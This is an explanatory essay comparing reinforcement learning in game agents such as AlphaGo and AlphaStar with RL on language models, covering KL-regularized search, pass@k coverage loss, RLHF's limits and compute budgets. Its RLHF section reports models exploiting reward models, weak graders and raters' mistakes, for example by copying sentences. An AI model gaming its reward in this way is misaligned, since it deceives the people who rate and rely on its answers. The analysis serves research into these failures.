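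Suppose people choose moves A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, c is 1, and untried moves have a Q of zero. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The first simulation tries A and returns −0.2. The next three go as follows:

| Simulations so far | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 | B | 0.4 |
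| 2 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.07 | B | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.09 | A | – |

The search leaves A, the most popular move, after a single poor evaluation and returns to it after B's average drops to 0.2. If the averages for A and B then stayed the same, the search would first try C after 28 simulations.

### A KL penalty inside the search

Researchers designed this rule by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a penalized optimization problem. They describe the search's policy by the share of simulations each move has received, with one extra visit added per move. With M legal moves, this is π(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (M + N). As the search runs, π tracks the policy that maximizes

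Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P ‖ π), where λ = c · √N / (M + N).

Increasing the probability of move a changes the objective at the rate Q(a) + λ · P(a)/π(a). Substituting the formulas for λ and π turns the second term into c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)), which is the search's bonus. Each simulation therefore goes to the move for which added probability would raise the objective fastest.

The KL divergence has the prior first, as in VPT's penalty, so the optimum has the form already given for that order, λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is a constant. Once N is much larger than M, λ falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the prior matters less as N grows. In the example, B has a probability of 25% under the prior. If the values stay at −0.2, 0.2 and 0, its optimal probability is 57% after three simulations, 82% after 100 and 98% after 10,000.

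Grill and colleagues also built a version of AlphaZero that used the exact optimum instead of the visit shares. It outperformed the original, especially with few simulations. In a short search, a newly discovered good move has few visits, but the exact formula reflects its value immediately.

### Stronger and more human at once

This penalty keeps the search close to the prior, and a larger c keeps it closer. If the prior comes from human games, the search stays close to human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* tested this idea in chess and Go before extending it to Diplomacy with piKL-hedge. (The paper prints the KL term with a plus sign, but its description shows that the term is a penalty.) The chess and Go tests used the Maia chess networks and a network trained on about 73,000 professional Go games. They ran 50 simulations per move and measured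 how often the search's top move matched the human's.

| Players predicted | Network alone | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

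The standard errors are about 0.1 points, so the gains for 1900-rated players and professionals are small but real. Search helped least with the weakest players, and the best value of c was lower for 1900-rated players than for the other two chess groups. The researchers suggest that stronger players plan further ahead and respond to smaller differences in value. A network that predicts moves without searching misses some of this planning. The strongest Maia network, for example, plays below the level of the people it imitates in all but the fastest games.

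Search also made the networks much stronger. With some settings, a network using search won more than 90% of games against the same network without search, and also predicted human moves better. Both sides sampled their moves from their policies, which probably hurt the network without search more, because its policy gave more weight to inferior moves.

Search can make a network less human-like if it gives the prior too little weight. At c = 0.5, every network predicted human moves less accurately with search than without it. Too little weight on the prior may also be why Maia's developers had seen accuracy fall when they added search.

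### From moves to tokens

The simplest way to search with a language model is best-of-n sampling. The language model proposes n candidate answers, as AlphaGo's policy network proposed moves, and a reward model or another judge picks one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, a sample of 256 will include a correct one 92% of the time, but the judge still has to identify it.

Value-guided decoding also evaluates unfinished answers. PPO trains a value network that scores partial answers, and developers usually discard it after training. In 2023, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues kept it and used it to guide a tree search over tokens, with the trained language model as the prior. People preferred the text produced by their method, PPO-MCTS, to ordinary samples from the same model.

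Tree search has been harder to use with tokens than with moves. DeepSeek abandoned it for training R1, partly because text has so many possible continuations. A bound from Grill and colleagues shows the effect of having more options. If the optimum stays fixed during the search, no move's visit share can differ from its optimal probability by more than (M − 1)/(M + N), where M is the number of available moves and N is the number of simulations. With 250 legal moves in Go and 1,600 simulations, the bound is 0.13. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the same number of simulations, it is 0.97, which guarantees almost nothing. Limiting the search to the 20 likeliest tokens lowers the bound to 0.01 but prevents the search from picking any other token.

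Evaluation is also harder for language models. A Go program can play a game to the end and apply the rules to find the winner, but a language model answering a mathematics question usually has no answer key, so the search relies on a learned estimate of quality. Searching longer then gives the search more chances to find answers that the estimate overrates, as happens in best-of-n sampling with a faulty reward model.

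### Many attempts at one problem

Researchers can separate finding a correct answer from recognizing it by measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Its expected value is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the problems, where p is the model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. Suppose a base model solves one of two problems in 30% of attempts and the other in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Similarly, AlphaGo's RL policy played better than its imitation policy but was less useful for guiding search.

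Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. They compared models trained on verifiable rewards with the models from which training had started. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on olympiad-level problems from a set called Omni-MATH, then tested it on others:

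| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Further training added little to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by more. The effect on pass@256 also depended on the algorithm. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL methods on the same test problems, three finished with a pass@256 slightly above the base model's.

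On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Some of these successes could be lucky guesses, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and the researchers sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. To check, they read the solutions to the problems that the models seldom got right. The base model had written at least one valid solution for five of the six such AIME problems with a clear verdict. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

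Two possible remedies did not restore the lost coverage. When the RL-trained model was sampled more randomly, to match the base model's variety, it still trailed the base model at large k. Adding a KL penalty with λ = 0.001 kept pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because the penalty is supposed to preserve the base model's behavior. Kirk and colleagues had also found that a heavier penalty reduced variety in RLHF.

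Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RL with verifiable rewards can achieve. They find that RL-trained models often solve fewer problems than their base models within a given number of attempts. But pass@k totals can't show whether RL taught a model to solve some new problems while it lost the ability to solve others.

### Problems gained and lost

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems and tested it on 976 others, with 256 attempts at each. The base model solved 711 of the 976 problems and missed 265.

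After two passes, the model in training solved 70 of the 265 problems that the base model had missed. By the end of training it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. So RL enabled the model to solve some new problems, but the model lost the ability to solve about four times as many.

Some of the gains are probably luck. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the base model may be able to solve problems it missed. If training did not change the success rate, a single correct answer is equally likely to come before or after training, but five correct answers would all come after it only 3% of the time. Of the 70 early gains, 27 had at least two correct answers and only three had five or more. The losses are better established, because the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost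 problems at least five times. These numbers all come from one training run of one fairly small model.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. Training used eight attempts per problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, which makes at least one success in 256 attempts practically certain. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it further concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favors. On two of the harder benchmarks, going from five passes to 20 raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

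They tested this explanation by training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. With no correct answers to reinforce, training could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. The trained model's pass@256 was higher than the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the tracking was, because the researchers changed which problems the model learned from.

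Their full method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3% (16 to 19 problems). On three larger benchmarks it stayed within half a point of the base model, while ordinary GRPO fell below the base model on all three. The evidence that the method prevents losses is therefore stronger than the evidence that it extends what a model can solve.

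*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that the losses should fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. But 92% of training groups of eight will contain no correct answer, and GRPO learns nothing directly from such a group. Training on other problems changes the same network and can make the rare solution even rarer before the model ever samples it. VPT's agent apparently lost skills in a similar way when it trained without a penalty.

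This loss comes from training on small samples, which provide too little information about rare solutions. The penalized objective itself does not require it, since at λ = 0.2 its optimum would raise the 1% success rate to 60%. Zhou proposes applying the KL penalty only to problems that the base model fails in all eight trial attempts, and training normally on the rest. The simplified mathematical account assumes one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer per problem, so it shows how such losses can arise but not how often they do.

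### When better odds become a new ability

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making a model's existing skills more reliable can give it new abilities, although the debate often treats the two as alternatives. Its reason is that a long solution succeeds only if every step does. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1.6 million attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the problem in 1.5% of attempts and have a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. In a pass@256 test, the ability to solve the problem would look completely new, although the model learned no new kind of step.

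Results from late 2026 are still mixed. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write specifications of what programs should do. After RL, it solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model before RL. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model had solved. This is good evidence that RL widened coverage at 256 attempts, but the gap had narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might catch up further with more attempts.

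Other work found much less expansion. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the gain in pass@1 into finishing more answers, solving familiar problems more reliably and solving new ones, and finds that the last is rare. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), RL seldom fixed failures on the kinds of physics problem that the base model had never solved in 64 attempts, but a warm-up added 33 points. In the warm-up, the model was given the relevant formula, then trained on its own solutions with the formula removed from the question.

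Some of the evidence that RL doesn't give models new abilities is weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result "decisive", but the reported drop in pass@64, from 66.7% to 63.3%, is a difference of one problem out of 30. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model answered correctly only after RL, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But the base model already solved them in 23.5% of single attempts, so they were never far beyond its ability.

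Help from a stronger model can extend coverage more dependably. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to a small number of these, then applied RL. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The comparison doesn't isolate RL's contribution, because Yue and colleagues had found that imitating a stronger model can extend coverage without RL afterward.

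Whether lost coverage matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks an olympiad question once is better off with a model that succeeds 28.3% of the time than one that succeeds 10.2%. The base model's advantage at 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right, for example by running programs against tests or submitting proofs to a proof checker. AlphaGo's search could evaluate every move it considered, so it could benefit from a broad human prior.

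## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

In each case below, developers trained a network to imitate people and then used RL to raise its reward. The last column lists only the losses researchers reported, so "none reported" may just mean that nobody looked for any.

| Case | Imitation data | Reward | What kept it near human behavior | Gain over imitation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
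| AlphaGo's RL policy | 160,000 Go games | Winning | Only its starting weights | Won over 80% of games against the imitation policy | Guided search less well |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 replays | Winning, plus following human strategies | Starting weights, KL penalty, human strategies as input | About 2,350 rating points against people | None reported |
| Diplodocus-High | About 46,000 Diplomacy games | Game score | Fixed anchor in every search | Scored 27% against people (equal share 14.3%), with no imitation agent in the tournament | Little accuracy in predicting people |
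| Cicero | 40,408 games with messages | Game score, for the planner only | Anchor for moves, no RL on language | 32.0% with RL's value network, 25.8% with one trained on human games | None reported |
| VPT | 70,000 hours of Minecraft video | Items on the way to a diamond pickaxe | KL penalty that weakened over time | From crafting tables to diamond pickaxes in 2.5% of games | Later skills, in the run without a penalty |
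| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recorded play | Predicted success at subtasks | KL penalty, frozen main network | Iron pickaxes in 29.0% of games, up from 16.9% | None reported |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Web text, then users' summaries | Reward model | KL penalty | Preferred to human summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a larger imitation model | Brevity, and quality when optimization went too far |
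| InstructGPT | Web text, then answers to about 13,000 prompts | Reward model | KL penalty, continued training on pretraining text | Preferred 73% of the time to a same-sized model trained on demonstrations | Some reading and translation skill |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14.8 trillion tokens of text | Correct answers in the right format | Very light KL penalty, movable anchor | AIME accuracy of 77.9%, up from 15.6% | Readable reasoning in one language |

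Most of these cases are successes, and developers write less about methods that fail. Exceptions include the 2019 dialogue models, which drew more positive reactions after RL but no better quality ratings, and DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models, which didn't raise the models' AIME scores.

### Comparing the gains

Converting the gains to one scale doesn't rank them reliably, because they were measured in different ways. If a preferred answer or a solved problem counts as a win, AlphaGo's RL policy gained about 240 Elo points, InstructGPT about 170 and R1-Zero about 510. The first number comes from games between two policies, the second from contractors' preferences and the third from an exam. Contractors might prefer one model's answers 73% of the time because of a small but consistent improvement in tone. R1-Zero also learned to write much longer solutions, so its gain includes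 the benefit of more computation per answer.

Other things often changed along with RL, such as the search that AlphaGo and Diplodocus used in matches and the league of opponents that AlphaStar trained against.

The best comparisons keep the network and the test the same. AlphaGo's two policies played each other without search, and Dreamer 4 followed the same list of subtasks before and after RL. R1-Zero was tested on the same exam throughout training, and contractors compared InstructGPT with a model of equal size that had learned only from demonstrations. AlphaStar's smaller experiments also separate the effect of RL from that of the KL penalty. RL improved on imitation by 84 points without the penalty and by 464 with it, so how much RL adds can depend on what else is in the objective.

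Recent commercial models allow a rougher comparison. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, does not reflect what RL adds later. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 at the same loss, about 0.904, with scores of 127 and 142.5.

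These models imitate text about equally well but differ in ability. RL does not explain all of the differences, since developers may also have changed the supervised fine-tuning, and o1 writes out long reasoning before it answers.

### Rules, raters and opponents

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024) that RLHF is much weaker than the method behind AlphaGo, because its reward comes from a model of people's opinions instead of the rules of a game.

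Karpathy imagined training AlphaGo by RLHF. People would look at pairs of Go positions and say which they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would learn to imitate this "vibe check", and RL would train the policy to reach positions that score well. Karpathy thinks this would have worked far less well than training on wins, because the score would be only a proxy for winning and the policy would soon learn to exploit it.

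Collecting more comparisons would not solve the problem. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons concern one kind of position. Random disagreement between labelers would mostly cancel out, leaving a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. But if 60% of labelers share a mistaken belief about such positions, the reward model will learn that belief, and more comparisons will only make it learn the mistake more precisely. Training on wins can correct the mistake, because positions that people undervalue still lead to wins. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer some corner sequences that were new to professionals, so even experts may have had such mistaken beliefs.

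The cases support Karpathy's account of how RLHF fails. Training too hard against a reward model eventually made answers worse, and DeepSeek used reward models for only the last 400 steps of R1's training. But RLHF can be very useful before answers start getting worse, as people's preference for InstructGPT shows.

In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy said that nobody had convincingly demonstrated "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. Within months, R1-Zero showed large gains from RL on problems with checkable answers. Defining an objective reward for summarizing an article, Karpathy's harder example, remains a problem. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* reports that he still had doubts as reasoning models advanced.

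AlphaGo's success is weak evidence that more RL will keep improving a language model trained with RLHF, because the reward is learned from human preferences rather than set by the rules of a game. It is much stronger evidence for RL on mathematics problems whose answers can be checked reliably.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has described another imaginary Go player, a version of AlphaZero trained only on games against people hired online, from beginners to experts. The agent would learn to exploit these people's weaknesses, sometimes with strange strategies that would never have occurred to them. They would influence what it learned, but it would not imitate them or do what they wanted.

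Byrnes used this example to explain how children learn from the people around them, and contrasted it with RLHF, where a rater can directly reward the behavior they want. A hired Go player could reward a behavior only by starting to lose on purpose, which would make no difference if the agent was already certain to win.

The example can still serve as a warning about RLHF, although this goes beyond Byrnes's use of it. A model trained hard enough to get high ratings may learn to exploit raters' mistakes as the Go player exploits its opponents'. There is good evidence that this happens with fixed models of people. BRBot learned to rely on the errors of simulated Diplomacy players, and language models have learned to exploit reward models and weak graders.

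There is less evidence about human raters themselves. OpenAI's 2019 summarization model learned to copy sentences, probably because some labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. But a language model has far less opportunity to practice against real people, since those labelers made only 60,000 choices, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A Go agent that wins by exploiting a weak opponent has also achieved its goal, unlike a language model that gets a high rating for a bad answer.

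### One game or most kinds of text

AlphaGo learned a single activity from human game records, whereas a language model learns from text about almost everything, so game agents are a poor guide to how much human behavior RL would remove from a language model. Nobody could ask AlphaGo's RL policy to play like a strong amateur again, but a user can ask a language model for a list of different stories or a plainer style and often get behavior that ordinary prompts no longer produce.

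Some game agents had a limited version of this flexibility, as when AlphaStar followed a human build order. But their developers had to choose the settings in advance, while a prompt can describe a situation that nobody planned for. Because language models handle many tasks, cheating learned on one can also spread to others, a risk that narrow game agents could not reveal.

Some researchers expect language models to stay closer to human behavior than AlphaZero did. They often argue that post-training mostly selects among behaviors the model learned from text. If so, a language model trained by RL should still write and reason in recognizably human ways instead of developing new ones.

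*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this question with chess. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from Lichess, using the same kind of network as a language model. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them with RL on puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. Because a chess position has few legal moves, the researchers could compare each move's probability before and after RL.

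If RL only sharpened the earlier policy, it would raise every probability to the same power and rescale the results to sum to 100%. With a power of 2, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%, and their order stays the same. Shen and colleagues found some sharpening on average, but this formula fit the results only moderately well.

On easy puzzles, RL mainly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favored. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. It also sometimes raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already favored, which helps explain why RL improved pass@1 more reliably than pass@16.

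So RL did more than sharpen existing preferences, but much of its effect could still count as selection among moves the model could already produce. A move with a 5% probability, for example, has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly during RL, which also suggests that few solutions were entirely new.

The selection account can't explain AlphaGo Zero, which had no human behavior to select from. AlphaStar is an intermediate case. It started from human strategies, and its training penalized departures from them, but its play still surprised professionals.

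### Harder opponents, longer tasks

AlphaGo Zero won about half its self-play games no matter how strong it became, whereas a fixed set of problems gets easier as a model improves. In GRPO with 16 answers per problem, a model that solves a problem 99% of the time gets all 16 right 85% of the time, and it learns nothing from those groups.

Self-play suggested a kind of continuing improvement that a fixed set of problems can't support, even if the answers are checked perfectly. To keep a language model learning, developers have to find harder problems and provide either the answers or a way to check them, whereas the rules of Go determine the result of every game.

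Training on problems with fixed answers protects against the private conventions that DORA developed in self-play, because a mathematics answer key doesn't change as the model learns. So DORA's failure is more relevant to language models that negotiate with copies of themselves than to models that solve equations alone.

Game agents and language models both varied in how long they acted before receiving a reward. A Go game lasts about 150 moves, and VPT took about 12,000 actions in ten minutes. OpenAI's GPT-2 style tasks used continuations of only 24 tokens, while R1-Zero could eventually write up to 65,536. Tokens and moves are not equivalent, because many tokens follow almost automatically from the earlier text, while a Go player usually has several reasonable moves.

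Results from StarCraft and Minecraft suggest that RL needs a strong imitation policy, and often a penalty for drifting from it, because successes are otherwise too rare to learn from. Rare success was less of a problem for the first RLHF models. A reward model scored every short output, so even a poor model could learn which of its outputs were better. Starting from a strong policy and preserving it matter more for systems that must take many correct steps before a check can reward them.

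Shen and colleagues' chess models also struggled with longer sequences, even after RL, when continuations ran to more than five moves. RL taught them to consider more alternatives and better moves, but did not make them look further ahead.

### How much computation goes to RL

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's imitation policy for about three weeks and its RL policy for one day. RL for the largest InstructGPT model used about 1.6% as much computation as pretraining. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* cites AI researcher Yann LeCun's 2016 comparison, in which learning to predict data is the cake and RL is the cherry on top. The lecture adds that RL for agents may now use a larger share of computation than this comparison suggests.

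The figures available for 2025 and 2026 support this, though few companies disclose them:

- A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company had used about as much computation for RL as for pretraining.
- Cursor, which makes programming software, said its model Composer 1.5 took more computation for RL than for pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).
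- Anthropic said it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, writes that this total includes RL, but gives no breakdown by stage.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributes the improvement over that period to post-training and more RL. The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are nearly equal, as expected if they shared a base.

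Shen and colleagues measured how best to divide a fixed computing budget between pretraining and RL. If developers stop pretraining earlier, they have more computation left for RL but start with a weaker model. Small budgets were best spent almost entirely on pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Using a formula fitted to their experiments, the researchers estimated the best share at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for one with 680 million.

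These percentages apply to pass@1 on chess puzzles. For pass@16, more pretraining was often a better use of the same computation. The best division may also depend on the training method. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which the best share for RL first rises and then falls as the total budget grows. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) questions the separation into stages. Mixing RL with training on text gave better results than separate stages at almost all budgets, at least on the tests of generalization. InstructGPT's developers had earlier mixed the two to prevent losses in other skills.

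AlphaStar spent 44 days on league training, while InstructGPT's RL stage was small, so AlphaStar was a poor guide to what would happen to InstructGPT. It becomes more relevant as developers devote more computation to RL. But giving RL a larger share of computation need not move a model proportionally further from human behavior, because pretraining gets a target for every token, while RL may get only one result for a solution of thousands of tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* warns that there is little data on how RL scales, and argues that RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3.

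### When people need to understand the agent

Whether an agent should resemble people depends on the task. Playing less like a human would have been no drawback for AlphaStar if it had won more games, but people also have to understand a Diplomacy ally or a chatbot that explains something.

Problems arise when people want an agent to behave like them but its training reward does not depend on whether it does. DORA's reward correctly measured the game score but not whether the agent followed human conventions, and R1-Zero's correctly measured the answer but not whether the model kept to one language.

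AlphaGo's example is therefore falsely reassuring about tasks that involve people. In Go, an agent with an exact reward can depart from human behavior to any degree, and the same may be true for a computer-checked proof that nobody has to read. But an agent acting as an ally or a teacher must have a reward or an anchor that covers what people need from it.

### Can developers drop the human data?

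Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. David Silver led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton is a founder of RL. They say that what AI can learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*).

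In comments collected as *All of Jesse Hoogland's Comments + Replies*, AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland describes human data as temporary scaffolding. In his account, developers start with imitation, add RL, and eventually find a way to skip imitation. His examples are the step from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, from Minecraft agents trained on human play to Dreamer 3, and from theorem provers trained on human proofs to DeepMind's AlphaProof. He expects reasoning models to follow the same path and thinks safety researchers pay too little attention to this possibility.

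AlphaZero is a strong example of learning from scratch, but Dreamer 3 and AlphaProof are weaker ones. VPT had found diamonds in Minecraft before Dreamer 3 did, and Dreamer 3 used an interface that made crafting easier. Dreamer 4 later used human recordings so that it could learn without playing the real game. DeepMind built AlphaProof on a pretrained language model, so it did not start from scratch.

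Agents without human data did much worse in StarCraft and Diplomacy. More computation or better exploration might fix this in StarCraft. Diplomacy is a harder case for Hoogland's view, because the agent has to learn human conventions, and more games against copies of itself would not teach them. It could learn them by playing with people, which would count as experience, but collecting enough games would be slow.

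Silver and Sutton's prediction fits the cases more easily, because they expect agents to learn mainly, but not only, from experience. R1-Zero learned without written demonstrations but started with a pretrained model. Shen and colleagues consider learning from experience alone impractical for language-model reasoning at present, because rewards would be too rare at the start.

Shen and colleagues also found that, at the budgets they tested, pretraining on more human games made later RL more productive. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of RL, and those trained on more tokens improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

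AlphaZero showed that a chess agent can become superhuman without any human games. Human games can still be valuable to a developer with little compute, even if a developer with enough compute for self-play doesn't need them. For general language, nobody has yet shown that enough compute would make human text unnecessary.

Developers were still paying for more human examples in 2025. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who describes companies spending billions of dollars on experts to write questions, answers and reasoning, which the companies then train models to imitate. Imitation was becoming more specialized while RL was growing, which suggests that developers were not about to remove imitation.

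Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is attempting the most direct test. Its investor Sequoia Capital says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is scaling RL with no pretraining and no human data. This describes the approach but isn't evidence that it works. A general agent trained this way would support Hoogland's view much more than success in another game would, particularly if the agent could also communicate with people.

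### Tasks with and without a check

It is also unclear how far the successes with exact rewards carry over to work that no program can score. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but in their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

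Rejection alone is limited evidence because reviewers also reject many papers by people, but other tests point in the same direction. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by the evaluation nonprofit METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

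These results fit the argument that RL helps most on tasks where a program can check for success. They don't show that RL helps only on those tasks, because the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can widen while performance on both improves. If success rose from 40% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 20% to 35% on open-ended ones, the gap would grow from 20 to 55 points. METR found some improvement on hard-to-score tasks.

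The gap may also have causes other than the reward. Open-ended work often takes longer, depends on unstated standards and leaves more room for a model to choose the wrong problem. Better graders would help if the main obstacle is the lack of a reliable reward, as long as models did not learn to exploit them. If models mainly lack practice at long projects, more RL on longer checkable tasks might also help. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with improved models, which should show whether performance on open-ended research is catching up.
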